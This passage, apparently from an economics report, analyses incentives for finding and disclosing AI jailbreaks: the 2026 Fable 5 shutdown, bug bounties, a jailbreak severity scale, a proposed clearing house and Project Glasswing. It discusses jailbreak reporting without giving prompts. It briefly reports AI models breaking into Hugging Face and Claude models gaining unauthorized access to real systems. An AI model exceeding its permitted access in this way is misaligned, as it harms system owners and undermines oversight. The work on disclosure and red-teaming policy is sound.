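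About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, arguing that Mythos-class models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris says the other signers had not read Amazon's report, so the letter reflects their views on such models in general and adds little about this jailbreak.

On the technical question, the evidence favors Anthropic. The company named the models that reproduced the result, and anyone with the report could repeat the comparison. The administration's published case rests on what the safeguard was supposed to protect. Its argument about procedure was stronger. It had asked for a fix and Anthropic had declined, and a government that cannot quickly judge how serious a jailbreak is may reasonably want a pause while it finds out. It is less clear that the administration needed to make the model unavailable to every foreigner in the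 world.

### The repair and the terms of return

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. When it blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said government testers had examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Moussouris had predicted before the repair that any attempt to fix the behavior would only make the model worse for defense. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she complained that defenders whose requests set off the classifier now get a weaker model. The repair may not have improved safety much. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same exploit, so an attacker whose request goes to Opus 4.8 may still get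 much of what Amazon's researchers got.

The terms of Fable's return deal more with future findings than with this one. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman describe a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for its current and future models and to report malicious activity. DW reports that Anthropic also promised to look actively for security risks and deal with them. The department kept the right to restore the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

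Anthropic published further commitments to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, notify officials when it identifies a significant jailbreak, and let them test the fix. It will also provide computing power and staff for joint research.

The government made these decisions case by case. Commerce Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). Other developers therefore have no published rule on which jailbreaks could lead to a shutdown. One person familiar with the events told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime".

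### Who could gain from such a finding

A finding that leads to a shutdown redistributes wealth, much as private news does in Hirshleifer's corn example, because customers who need a working model will turn to a competitor. The Fable 5 shutdown also destroyed some value, since defenders and other users lost the model for about two and a half weeks, and those who switched presumably got one that suited them less well.

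A developer that finds a flaw in a rival's model may also have the same motive as Hirshleifer's speculators to publicize what it knows. After June 2026 every developer knew that a fairly simple jailbreak, reported to the right official, could take a competitor's best product off the market. That knowledge raises the private value of looking for flaws in other companies' models, whether or not anyone who called the White House had this in mind.

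Amazon is an awkward example of such a rival. It develops AI models and belongs to the Frontier Model Forum alongside Anthropic, but it has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* described Amazon as turning in its own portfolio company. Amazon's cloud business sells access to Claude, so the order left it with one less product to sell, and Amazon's own staff also lost access to the models.

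These interests can offset one another, as an invented example shows. Suppose a shutdown costs a developer 100, of which 60 goes to its rivals as customers switch. A rival that picks up a third of this gains 20. If that rival also owns 15 percent of the developer, it loses 15 through its stake, and if it loses another 10 in cloud sales while the model is unavailable, it ends up 5 worse off. Without Amazon's real figures, we can't tell whether Amazon stood to gain or lose overall, but simple rivalry is a weak explanation for what it did.

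Amazon may have been worried about an attack that used a model running on its servers, or may simply have answered the government's question. It may also have reported the jailbreak without expecting a shutdown. The other five companies could have had different interests, but Axios does not name them.

The Forum's pool could not have prevented this, because its limits on use do not cover findings that a member makes itself. To keep one member's test of another from being used against the tested developer, a pool would need a further rule, such as giving that developer a fixed time to respond before the tester tells anyone else. The rule would need an exception for emergencies, and members would disagree about what counts as one, as Anthropic and the administration did.

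### How a penalty changes the search for one's own flaws

The threat of a shutdown can make a developer search its own model more or less, depending on what sets it off. In the worked model of four developers, one working alone loses 100 if it misses a flaw, pays 10 per unit of search, and chooses 90 percent coverage. Now add a shutdown that would cost it 400. An outsider might report a flaw that the developer missed, or the government might hear about one that the developer found and repaired itself. Finding the flaw is then worth

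100 + 400 × (chance of a shutdown if it misses the flaw − chance if it finds the flaw).

| Chance of a shutdown if the developer misses the flaw | Chance if it finds and repairs the flaw | Value of finding the flaw | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 90% |
| 20% | 0 | 180 | 94.4% |
| 20% | 20% | 100 | 90% |
| 0 | 20% | 20 | 50% |

A developer will search harder for flaws if finding and repairing them first lets it avoid a shutdown. It will search as much as before if it suffers equally however a flaw comes to light. It will search less if its own discoveries make a shutdown more likely, and it will stop searching once flaws it finds are at least 22.5 percentage points more likely to cause a shutdown than flaws it never noticed.

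If the administration's account is right, the second row describes Anthropic's situation. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access, "this would have never happened". Developers who believe this account have good reason to look for jailbreaks in their own models and fix them quickly.

Anthropic's account, that every model has narrow jailbreaks and no developer can find them all, leads to a different conclusion. If this is right, more searching would hardly reduce the chance that an outsider finds and reports one. A developer's best protection would be to block far more requests than necessary, or to stay on good terms with the government. Moussouris wrote in July that every American developer was under pressure to adopt oversensitive safeguards, as one would expect if developers believed Anthropic's account.

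The terms of Fable's return may make it riskier for Anthropic to find flaws. Anthropic has promised to report significant jailbreaks to the government, which can reimpose the license requirement. The promise does no harm if officials treat a quick report as a sign of care, but if they treat it as evidence that the model is unsafe, the red team's findings will count against Anthropic's own product. The company will then be tempted to define "significant" narrowly or to keep poor records. A rule protecting developers that report and fix a flaw within a set time would remove much of that temptation.

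Asking for a second opinion can be risky. According to Kahn, an unnamed official told Axios that the administration saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", and that Anthropic might have inflamed the dispute by consulting her. A developer that took this remark seriously would show its findings to fewer outside experts or choose them for their politics.

Moussouris also warned that export controls can directly obstruct sharing findings. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among countries to control exports of weapons and related technology, added controls on "intrusion software". These were worded so broadly that they also covered exchanging reports about software flaws, and she was one of the technical experts who spent years negotiating exemptions. The 2026 order covered models rather than reports, but a similar order with broader wording could make it illegal for one developer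 to send a jailbreak to another developer's foreign staff.

The penalty also had little to do with how strong a developer's safeguards were. Fable 5, back on sale by July, held up far better than two competitors' models in FAR.AI's tests that month. Officials were concerned with what the underlying model could do. By that standard, a developer risks the penalty mainly when its model is among the most capable, which is also when outsiders most need to know what its red team has found.

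### What developers did afterwards

Besides its promises to the government, Anthropic announced a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock and a channel for researchers to submit them. Within three weeks of the shutdown, it had also begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon and other partners. These steps should bring Anthropic more findings from outside, but they do not show whether its own staff search more or less than before.

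The shutdown did not stop companies from disclosing serious incidents. OpenAI announced its models' July break-in at Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company's president, Greg Brockman, discussed the continuing investigation with journalists. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

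These disclosures are only weak evidence that developers will also share jailbreaks. The owner of a computer system may notice a break-in, so a company that stays silent risks having someone else report it. In Hirshleifer's terms, news of such an incident is close to foreknowledge. A jailbreak that a red team finds in its own model can stay secret for months, and the developer can fix it without telling anyone, so a disclosure penalty should have the most effect on findings of this kind.

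There is also no good public evidence on how other developers responded. Moussouris's claim about oversensitive safeguards is about the pressure on those developers, and she did not measure what they did. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, whom Nolan quotes, warned within days of the event that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. A researcher could test this prediction by checking whether developers described fewer of their own jailbreaks in the safety reports they published with new models after June 2026 than before. If they did, the number that outside testers found in the same models would help show whether the cause was better safeguards or less candor.

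## Paying for findings: bounties, severity scales and a proposed clearing house

Besides using its own staff, a developer can pay outsiders to find flaws through a bug bounty, a standing offer of money for reports of security flaws. Software companies have run bounties for years, and two leading AI developers now run them for jailbreaks. A bounty gives the finder a reward that does not depend on keeping the finding secret, and Arrow thought a market would struggle to provide such a reward. But a developer will pay no more than a finding is worth to it, and the terms of current programs can stop the finding from reaching anyone else.

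### The present programs and their terms

OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks that get their models to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, no other frontier developer offers a concrete way to report a jailbreak. Researchers must apply to join the bounties and, if accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement. The developer then grades submissions against criteria the researchers cannot see. Some bounties stay open for only a month or two and cover one product or a narrow type of attack.

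The agreements have no time limit. Anthropic's forbids participants from revealing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the program without its express consent, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is legally unclear whether a participant may warn a second developer whose model has the same flaw.

That uncertainty can make a worthwhile search unprofitable. Suppose a jailbreak takes $60,000 of work to find and would save each of four developers $40,000. No single developer will pay enough to cover the work. A finder paid by two of them would make a profit, but signing the first agreement may prevent the second payment.

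After the government forced Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, Anthropic opened a program, on very different terms, for reporting jailbreaks that get the model to help with cyberattacks. Reports go through HackerOne, which manages bug reports for other organizations (Quartz, 2026).

| Program | Who can take part | Payment | Telling other developers | Publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, weapons jailbreaks | Accepted applicants who sign an agreement | Yes | Legally unclear | Only with the developer's consent |
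| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | No | Allowed | Allowed after agreeing on the timing |
| Google, Meta and SpaceXAI | Their programs exclude jailbreaks | No | – | – |

A finder can therefore be paid or be free to disclose the finding, but not both. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic had just lost a product over a cyber jailbreak. The subject matter may also explain some of it. Security researchers have long published software flaws once a patch exists, but no patch can protect people from a recipe for a nerve agent. That is a good reason to keep a model's answers secret, but not to stop a finder from privately warning another developer.

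Developers without a program can be hard to reach. SpaceXAI tells people to email reports about its models. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers and has contacts at others. He says developers listen to him but dispute how serious a finding is and decide alone when to fix it. Both men look for jailbreaks and would benefit from better terms, but no one disputes that the contracts contain the terms they object to.

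Independent researchers also run a legal risk. Trying to get harmful answers from a model breaks the developers' usage policies, and the promises that protect ordinary security researchers from legal action may not apply where a bounty program excludes jailbreaks.

Some capable people stay away from bounties. When OpenAI offered one for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, a Hacker News user wrote that the work suited them but that signing the required agreement was "a lot to ask". Others publish their findings on X. Anthropic has warned that a malicious finder with no well-paid legitimate outlet might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

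### What happened when Google tripled its rewards

Better evidence on how finders respond to money comes from ordinary software. In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main bug bounty for the first time in about a decade. The maximum for a flaw in its most sensitive systems rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least sensitive systems did not change. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the flaws reported from January 2023 until the change with those reported in the six months after it, a total of 957 distinct flaws from 487 people. It used two other Google programs, whose rewards had not changed, as a comparison.

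They measured the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in findings divided by the percentage change in the average payment. An elasticity of 1 means that doubling the payment doubles the number of findings.

| Flaws reported | Per month, before and after | Average payment, before and after | Elasticity (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 and 48.3 | $1,507 and $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09–0.45) |
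| High or critical severity | 9.9 and 15.3 | $2,292 and $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08–0.58) |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 and 4.7 | $5,064 and $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36–5.39) |
| Flaws in the most sensitive systems | about 0.3 and 3.3 | more than doubled | 7.24 (2.20–32.44) |

Higher pay brought in few extra flaws overall. Google's average monthly spending almost quadrupled while reports rose by 37 percent, so each additional flaw cost about $11,500. Higher pay had a much stronger effect on the number of exceptional reports, and each additional one cost about $16,800. The figure for the most sensitive systems is too uncertain to use for planning, because Google had received only about one such flaw every three months.

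Wang and colleagues conclude that higher rewards bring in more high-value flaws. This is true if value means the importance of the system or the quality of the report, but if it means the severity of the attack, the elasticity was hardly higher than for flaws in general. They also checked for a sudden jump in July 2024, which would be stronger evidence that the rewards were the cause, and found a clear one only for the most sensitive systems. The comparison programs showed no significant change.

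The number of newcomers per month did not rise, but established finders turned to harder targets and a small group of unusually productive newcomers arrived. Wang and colleagues suggest that professional finders go where the pay is good, while incidental finders come across a flaw as they use a product and report it as long as the payment covers their trouble. If jailbreakers are similar, Anthropic's unpaid cyber program will mostly receive reports from incidental finders.

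Some of the productive newcomers may have come from other companies' bounties, since no other large program raised its rewards in that period. To that extent, Google's higher rewards only drew researchers away from those companies. AI developers who bid against one another for the few people who are very good at jailbreaking would resemble the people in Hirshleifer's corn example who race to get the same news. They would pay more for much the same findings. Developers who paid jointly would have no reason to outbid one another.

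The study does not show whether Google's own engineers would have found the same flaws later. The market it describes has also changed since, because in 2025 AI tools became popular for finding bugs and writing reports.

### Setting a price: Anthropic's severity scale

A finder who shows a developer a jailbreak before they agree on a price faces Arrow's problem of selling information, because the developer then has the finding without having paid for it. Announcing rewards in advance helps only if the finder trusts how severity will be graded. A developer that grades in private can call a serious jailbreak minor, which saves money and lets it keep claiming that its model withstood outside testing. A published severity scale makes this harder. Developers who share the cost of rewards also need a common scale, because a finding that one of them rates as most severe may matter little to another.

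Anthropic published a draft of such a scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, when Fable 5 returned in July 2026. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which software companies use to rate flaws. The five levels are 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes and add the scores to determine its level.

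| Axis | What it measures | What gives a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Output that helps only novices, or that an expert must sort through to find what works |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | Working on a single software flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with AI it takes to turn the technique into an attack | A technique that only a skilled user can turn into an attack |
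| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it confidential |

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak has exposed an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, if no repair is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with other unrepaired findings.

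Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have rated as severe. A jailbreak that gets a model to find the same flaw today rates 0. The flaw is now public and every scanner detects it, so attackers gain nothing from the jailbreak.

Applied to payment, this rule gives finders a reason to report early, before other tools can find the same flaw. It also fits Hirshleifer's view that information is worth little once everyone has it. The rule happens to support Anthropic's side of the Fable 5 dispute, in which the company argued that weaker models could find the same flaws.

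The rule works badly when several models share a flaw. The draft measures capability gain against what attackers can already use, including "comparable publicly deployed resources", and a rival's model may well count. If one jailbreak gets the same help from four models, each developer can point to the other three and score its own model's capability gain as zero. Each would be right that fixing only its own model changes little, but attackers would lose the help if all four developers fixed the flaw. To account for this, somebody would have to grade the finding once for all the models together.

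Discoverability is also an awkward basis for payment, though it belongs in a measure of risk because a flaw that attackers will probably never find is less urgent. A hard jailbreak that took months to find and was kept private scores lowest on this axis, while a trick copied from a public forum scores highest. The Google study suggests that extra money helps most with difficult, high-quality work, so a bounty that followed the scale exactly would pay least for the work it could probably encourage most. Software security has a separate score, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, for how likely attackers are to use a flaw. AI developers could similarly leave discoverability out of the price of a jailbreak and use it only to decide what to fix first.

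Small disagreements about a finding's level would be expensive. If each level is four times as serious as the last and level 1 pays $2,000, level 4 should pay $128,000, and a finder marked down from 4 to 3 loses $96,000. Under the draft, nobody may lower a level after adding up the scores, but a developer that assigns the scores itself can still score each axis too low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish enough detail for an outside expert to check a grade, and to let finders appeal to an independent assessor. A developer would need its leadership's approval to overrule the assessor, and published statistics would include the decision.

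In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system that is also similar to CVSS. According to Ferreira, it grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond to the first three of Anthropic's axes. A price based only on those three would not penalize a finder for being discreet. The idea of a rating system now has the support of an industry body, not only of a single company that had just lost a product over a disputed jailbreak. But the Forum's members develop the models that would be graded, so its support does not make the grading independent.

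### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose handing the grading and much of the rest of the process to an independent organization. Their model is coordinated disclosure, a practice that software companies and security researchers settled on after years of conflict. The finder reports a flaw to the company privately and promises to wait, usually for a few months, before publishing. The company uses that time to repair the flaw, and it has a reason to hurry because the finder will publish whether or not the repair is ready. An agreement that permanently silences the finder removes that pressure.

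When a flaw affects many companies, a coordinator can tell all of them. The CERT Coordination Center at the Software Engineering Institute has done this since 1988. It receives reports, works with the affected companies on repairs, and publishes an advisory when the repairs are out, so no single company can keep the finding secret.

The proposed clearing house would do the same for jailbreaks in already released models:

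1. It would accept reports all year from users and researchers, after checking who they are.
2. It would grade each report on a common scale, with outside specialists to judge whether, say, a model's instructions for a weapon would work.
3. It would tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited period for repairs. It could also hold shared data for training classifiers.
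4. After that period, it would pay the finder from a fund supplied by the developers, help the finder publish with credit, and release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long repairs took.

Part of the proposed clearing house already exists, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out. In July 2026, academics at six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, a free, open-source program that sends reports of AI flaws directly into the CERT Coordination Center's process. The project is at an early stage, and developers can ignore the reports it sends them. It only routes reports, so a clearing house would still need a grading scale and money.

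Unlike the Frontier Model Forum's pool, the clearing house would also reach non-members such as SpaceXAI. Its findings would come from people who do not sell a competing model and so would have less reason to withhold them from other developers. Its statistics would provide some of the evidence that the Forum has not published. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to rewrite their agreements so that finders can warn governments and other developers immediately, and can describe their work in general terms after a repair. They also want the Forum to publish how much its members use the pool.

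### Does a joint fund cure free-riding?

In the worked model of four developers, a joint fund can leave the total amount of search unchanged, although it seems to answer Arrow by having everyone who benefits from a finding help to pay for it. In the pool with full transfer, the developers together buy 2.30 units of search without a fund, although 3.69 would be best for them as a group. Suppose they put a total of 10 into a fund that buys one unit of search from outsiders, who look for the same flaws at the same price. Each developer then needs less search from its own staff, and together they cut their own search by exactly one unit. The fund only moves work from employees to outsiders, so coverage stays at 90 percent and the total cost stays at 63.0.

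The fund starts to improve coverage once it buys more than 2.30 units, because by then the developers have stopped doing any search of their own. At 3.69 units, with the developers' red teams still idle, the fund costs each developer 9.2 and reaches the best possible result of 97.5 percent coverage at a total cost of 46.9.

A joint fund works much better if outsiders find what employees miss. Suppose each of four developers faces two flaws that would each cost it 50, and only outsiders can find the second. The best fund spends 30 on the second flaw, or 7.5 per developer, and reduces the expected losses from it from 200 to 10. The developers still have no reason to cut their own search for the first flaw. The fund should therefore pay for methods and specialties that the developers' own teams lack, and pay little for tricks that any competent team would find. The severity scales do not measure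 whether a developer's own team would have found a flaw, but the clearing house could ask each developer to register its own findings, and then check which outside reports were new.

Someone still has to set the contributions, and the proposal leaves open who. If each developer in this example chose its own, together they would fund enough search for 80 percent coverage against the second flaw instead of the optimal 95 percent. They would be free-riding on each other's contributions rather than on each other's searches. Even with an agreement in place, each developer would do better by staying out. A member's contribution and remaining expected loss total 10.0. If it left and the other three chose the best fund for themselves, it would pay nothing and have an expected loss of 3.3.

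A clearing house can hardly use the usual answer to free-riding, which is to exclude those who do not pay, because if it hid a dangerous jailbreak from a developer, that developer's users could still misuse it. Contributions would therefore probably have to be compulsory, either by law or through a fee charged by a standards body that developers cannot easily avoid joining. A levy based on how much people use each model would roughly match the harm a flaw could do, whereas equal shares would favor the largest developers. If developers set the size of the fund, they will leave out harm to third parties, so governments have a reason to pay part of it, as Arrow recommended for research.

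The way developers pay also affects how hard their own teams search for flaws. Suppose that, however developers pay, outsiders catch half of the flaws a developer's team misses before attackers find them. A flaw that an attacker finds first costs the developer 100. If the developer's contribution to the fund is fixed, a missed flaw costs it only 50 on average, so it spends less on searching. It has more reason to search if it must pay a charge for each missed flaw that outsiders catch.

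| How the developer pays for outside findings | Flaws its own team finds | Flaws found by its team or outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| There are no outside finders | 90% | 90% |
| Fixed contribution to a joint fund | 80% | 90% |
| Charge of 50 for each flaw outsiders find first | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Charge of 100 for each flaw outsiders find first | 90% | 95% |

When a developer pays a fixed contribution, all the outsiders' work replaces work its own team would have done. If the developer is instead charged the loss that the outsiders prevented, its team searches as hard as before and the outsiders' findings are additional. A clearing house could use both, with fixed contributions covering its running costs and charges covering the bounties. However, the charges would give a developer a reason to dispute every severity grade, or to say that its team already knew about the flaw. Registering its own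 findings in advance would at least settle the second kind of dispute.

### Objections and replies

Google does not think disclosure programs suit jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two of them, a thumbs-down button with a label for unsafe answers and a form for reporting illegal content. The button brings no acknowledgment, and the form carries a warning that Google may take no action. Neither has room to explain a method that works across hundreds of requests. Google does take part in other sharing efforts, as a member of the Forum's pool and a contributor to the draft severity scale.

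I think Google's argument is a weak reason to refuse reports but a stronger reason not to publish them on a deadline. A developer needs to know about a flaw even if the repair will take a year. But coordinated disclosure assumes that the repair will be ready when the waiting period ends, and blocking one jailbreak may not fix the weakness behind it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that repairs take so long, but their better answer is to revise agreements so that finders can publish a general description while keeping the full prompts and harmful answers confidential.

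Telling governments at the same time as developers may frighten developers more than publication does. A developer that fears a shutdown like Fable 5's will not want to fund a channel that sends officials reports about its own models. Developers would be more willing to join the clearing house if officials promised not to act during the repair period unless attackers were already using the jailbreak.

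Liability has a similar effect. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer may avoid documenting its models' risks because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". This may be one reason reports go unanswered. Developers do care about liability. In April 2026 OpenAI testified for SB 3444, a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm from frontier AI, though it withdrew its support after a public backlash. A clearing house would keep its own dated record of each report, so a developer could no longer protect itself by ignoring one. This would improve safety if developers had to take part, but it gives them another reason to stay out while participation is voluntary.

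A collection of working jailbreaks for every leading model would also attract thieves, and the CERT Coordination Center's 2003 leak shows that coordinators can lose control of what they hold. The clearing house could limit the damage by testing each jailbreak itself and sending the exact prompts only to developers whose models are vulnerable. Other developers would get a description of the method.

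Paying for reports will bring in bad ones too. Most reports to Google's bounty lead to no repair, and Wang and colleagues note that poor AI-written reports heavily burdened reviewers at many bounty programs in 2025. A jailbreak is easier to check than many software flaws, because a reviewer can run it on the model. But it takes a specialist to judge whether the answer would really help someone make a weapon, and specialists would probably be the clearing house's scarcest resource.

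The proposal covers reports from outsiders, so developers would still choose whether to share what their own teams find. But it could make secrecy less profitable. In the worked model, a developer acting alone chose coverage of 95 percent when it could win business worth 100 by keeping a finding from its rivals. If there is an even chance that an outsider will report the same flaw to everyone before customers switch, the expected gain falls to 50 and coverage to 93.3 percent. The developer would do less of the search that Hirshleifer considered wasteful, and its rivals would hear about more flaws in time to repair them.

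## Sharing findings about dangerous capabilities: Project Glasswing and models of AI races

A dangerous capability, unlike a jailbreak, is partly good news about a developer's product. A model that can find flaws in software can also help the software's owners repair them, and many owners will pay for that help. Announcing the capability attracts customers and investors, so the developer has a motive to publicize it and also to exaggerate it. Hirshleifer's speculators had the same motive to publicize their information, but the finder of a jailbreak usually lacks it.

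But rivals also learn from the announcement that such a model can be built and, as in Ding's work on safety warnings, get some idea of how far ahead its developer is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a public warning would save a developer 15 because defenders could prepare, and would bring it new business worth 10. The warning would also help rivals catch up two months sooner, and each month of lead is worth 20. The developer would gain 25 and lose 40, so it would keep quiet, even if the warning would have spared outsiders 200. If it told only the companies whose software was at risk, and the chance of rivals finding out was one in four, it would gain 15 and expect to lose 10, so it would share the finding. The Frontier Model Forum's pool covers "capabilities of concern", but a developer that shared a finding there would be telling those same rivals.

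### What Anthropic disclosed and withheld

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic did not offer the model to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a program that gave selected organizations access so that they could repair their software before other developers had similar models. The named partners included three large cloud providers (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

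*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical account published the same day, reported thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had produced only two in several hundred attempts.

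Carlini and colleagues withheld details of more than 99 percent of the flaws because the software's owners had not yet repaired them. They published a hash for some of these flaws. A hash is a short code computed from a document, which lets anyone check later that the document has not changed. They promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

They were much more open about what rivals would want to know. They explained that the model works on an isolated copy of a program, gets a one-paragraph instruction to find a flaw, and starts with the files most likely to contain one. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. They also wrote that Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this work, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A rival could conclude that it needed no special training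 method and would reach similar abilities by continuing its existing work.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which develop AI models themselves, joined as partners. A week later, OpenAI separately released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests, and expanded its access program to thousands of verified defenders, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*. OpenAI had presumably begun this work before Anthropic's announcement, so the timing is weak evidence of whether the announcement sped up OpenAI's research. The announcement may have affected when OpenAI released the model and to how many people.

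### Many flaws found, few repaired

By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to a progress report also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

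These figures come from the companies themselves. Outsiders can follow only the flaws that Anthropic finds in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the early counts of reports and repairs, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November:

| Flaws in open-source software | May 22 | November 2 |
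|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a known repair rose from 6 to 12 percent, but thousands remained open. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they needed time to write repairs. Companies repaired their own code much faster. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic product used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws. A warning has social value in Hirshleifer's sense only if someone can act on it, and much open-source software had too few people to do the repairs.

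The security company VulnCheck judged the project harshly in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted only 217 repaired flaws in Anthropic's public ledger and 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the standard catalog of software flaws, about 0.5 percent of the year's total. Attackers had used only two of the 442. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 reports and confirmed six as minor flaws.

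Some of this criticism is weaker than it looks. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) argues that part of it misreads Anthropic's figures. The dashboard showed 629 repairs on the date for which VulnCheck counted 217, perhaps because the ledger hides many entries until a waiting period ends. Attackers had used only two of the flaws, which is also what one would expect if the owners repaired most of them before the details came out. The curl result is harder to dismiss, though it concerns a newer service that sends maintainers reports without the usual human check.

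VulnCheck's count of duplicates is more relevant to Hirshleifer's argument. The ledger listed two duplicates in early September and about 1,670 in November. VulnCheck had warned that the longer a finding is left pending, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. The jump may partly reflect late record-keeping, since Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches. Still, flaws that others would soon have found are closer to foreknowledge than to discovery, and a warning about them quickly loses its value.

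In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also complained that Anthropic withheld the details and asked for trust. The UK's AI Security Institute independently confirmed that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. But that test measures the ability to carry out a long attack, so it does not settle whether other models find flaws equally well.

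### Who gained from learning first

The launch partners gained time, and much of the benefit spread to people who knew nothing about the project, because a fix to a browser or an operating system protects everyone who installs it. Other benefits stayed with the partners. The model helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, for example, and security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks got early access to a tool their competitors lacked. Anthropic gained publicity and future customers, since partners would pay for the model once their free use ran out.

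Early repairs can also hurt organizations that are slow to install them. A published repair shows attackers where the flaw was, and Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn known flaws into working attacks. A hospital that takes months to update its computers may be in more danger after the repair comes out than before.

The power, water, healthcare and communications industries had few members in the first group. On June 2, eight weeks after the launch, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) names these industries among the additions and predicts that many other companies will have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Suppose attackers get one nine months after the launch, and an organization with access repairs a quarter of its remaining flaws each month. An organization that started at the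 launch has 8 percent of its flaws left when the attackers arrive. One that started two months later has 13 percent left, and one that never started has all of them. The delay did some harm, but much less than being left out would have done.

Starting with the makers of widely used software was therefore reasonable, because they could protect the most people per invitation. The case for admitting one large bank before its competitors is weaker. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the organizations it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. Judging organizations by the number of people affected favors large ones and leaves small ones, such as a town's water company, to rely on their suppliers. Anthropic also had commercial ties to some of those it chose first, including Amazon, one of its investors. It suggested that an independent body might eventually be best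 placed to do such work, which would remove this conflict of interest.

### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

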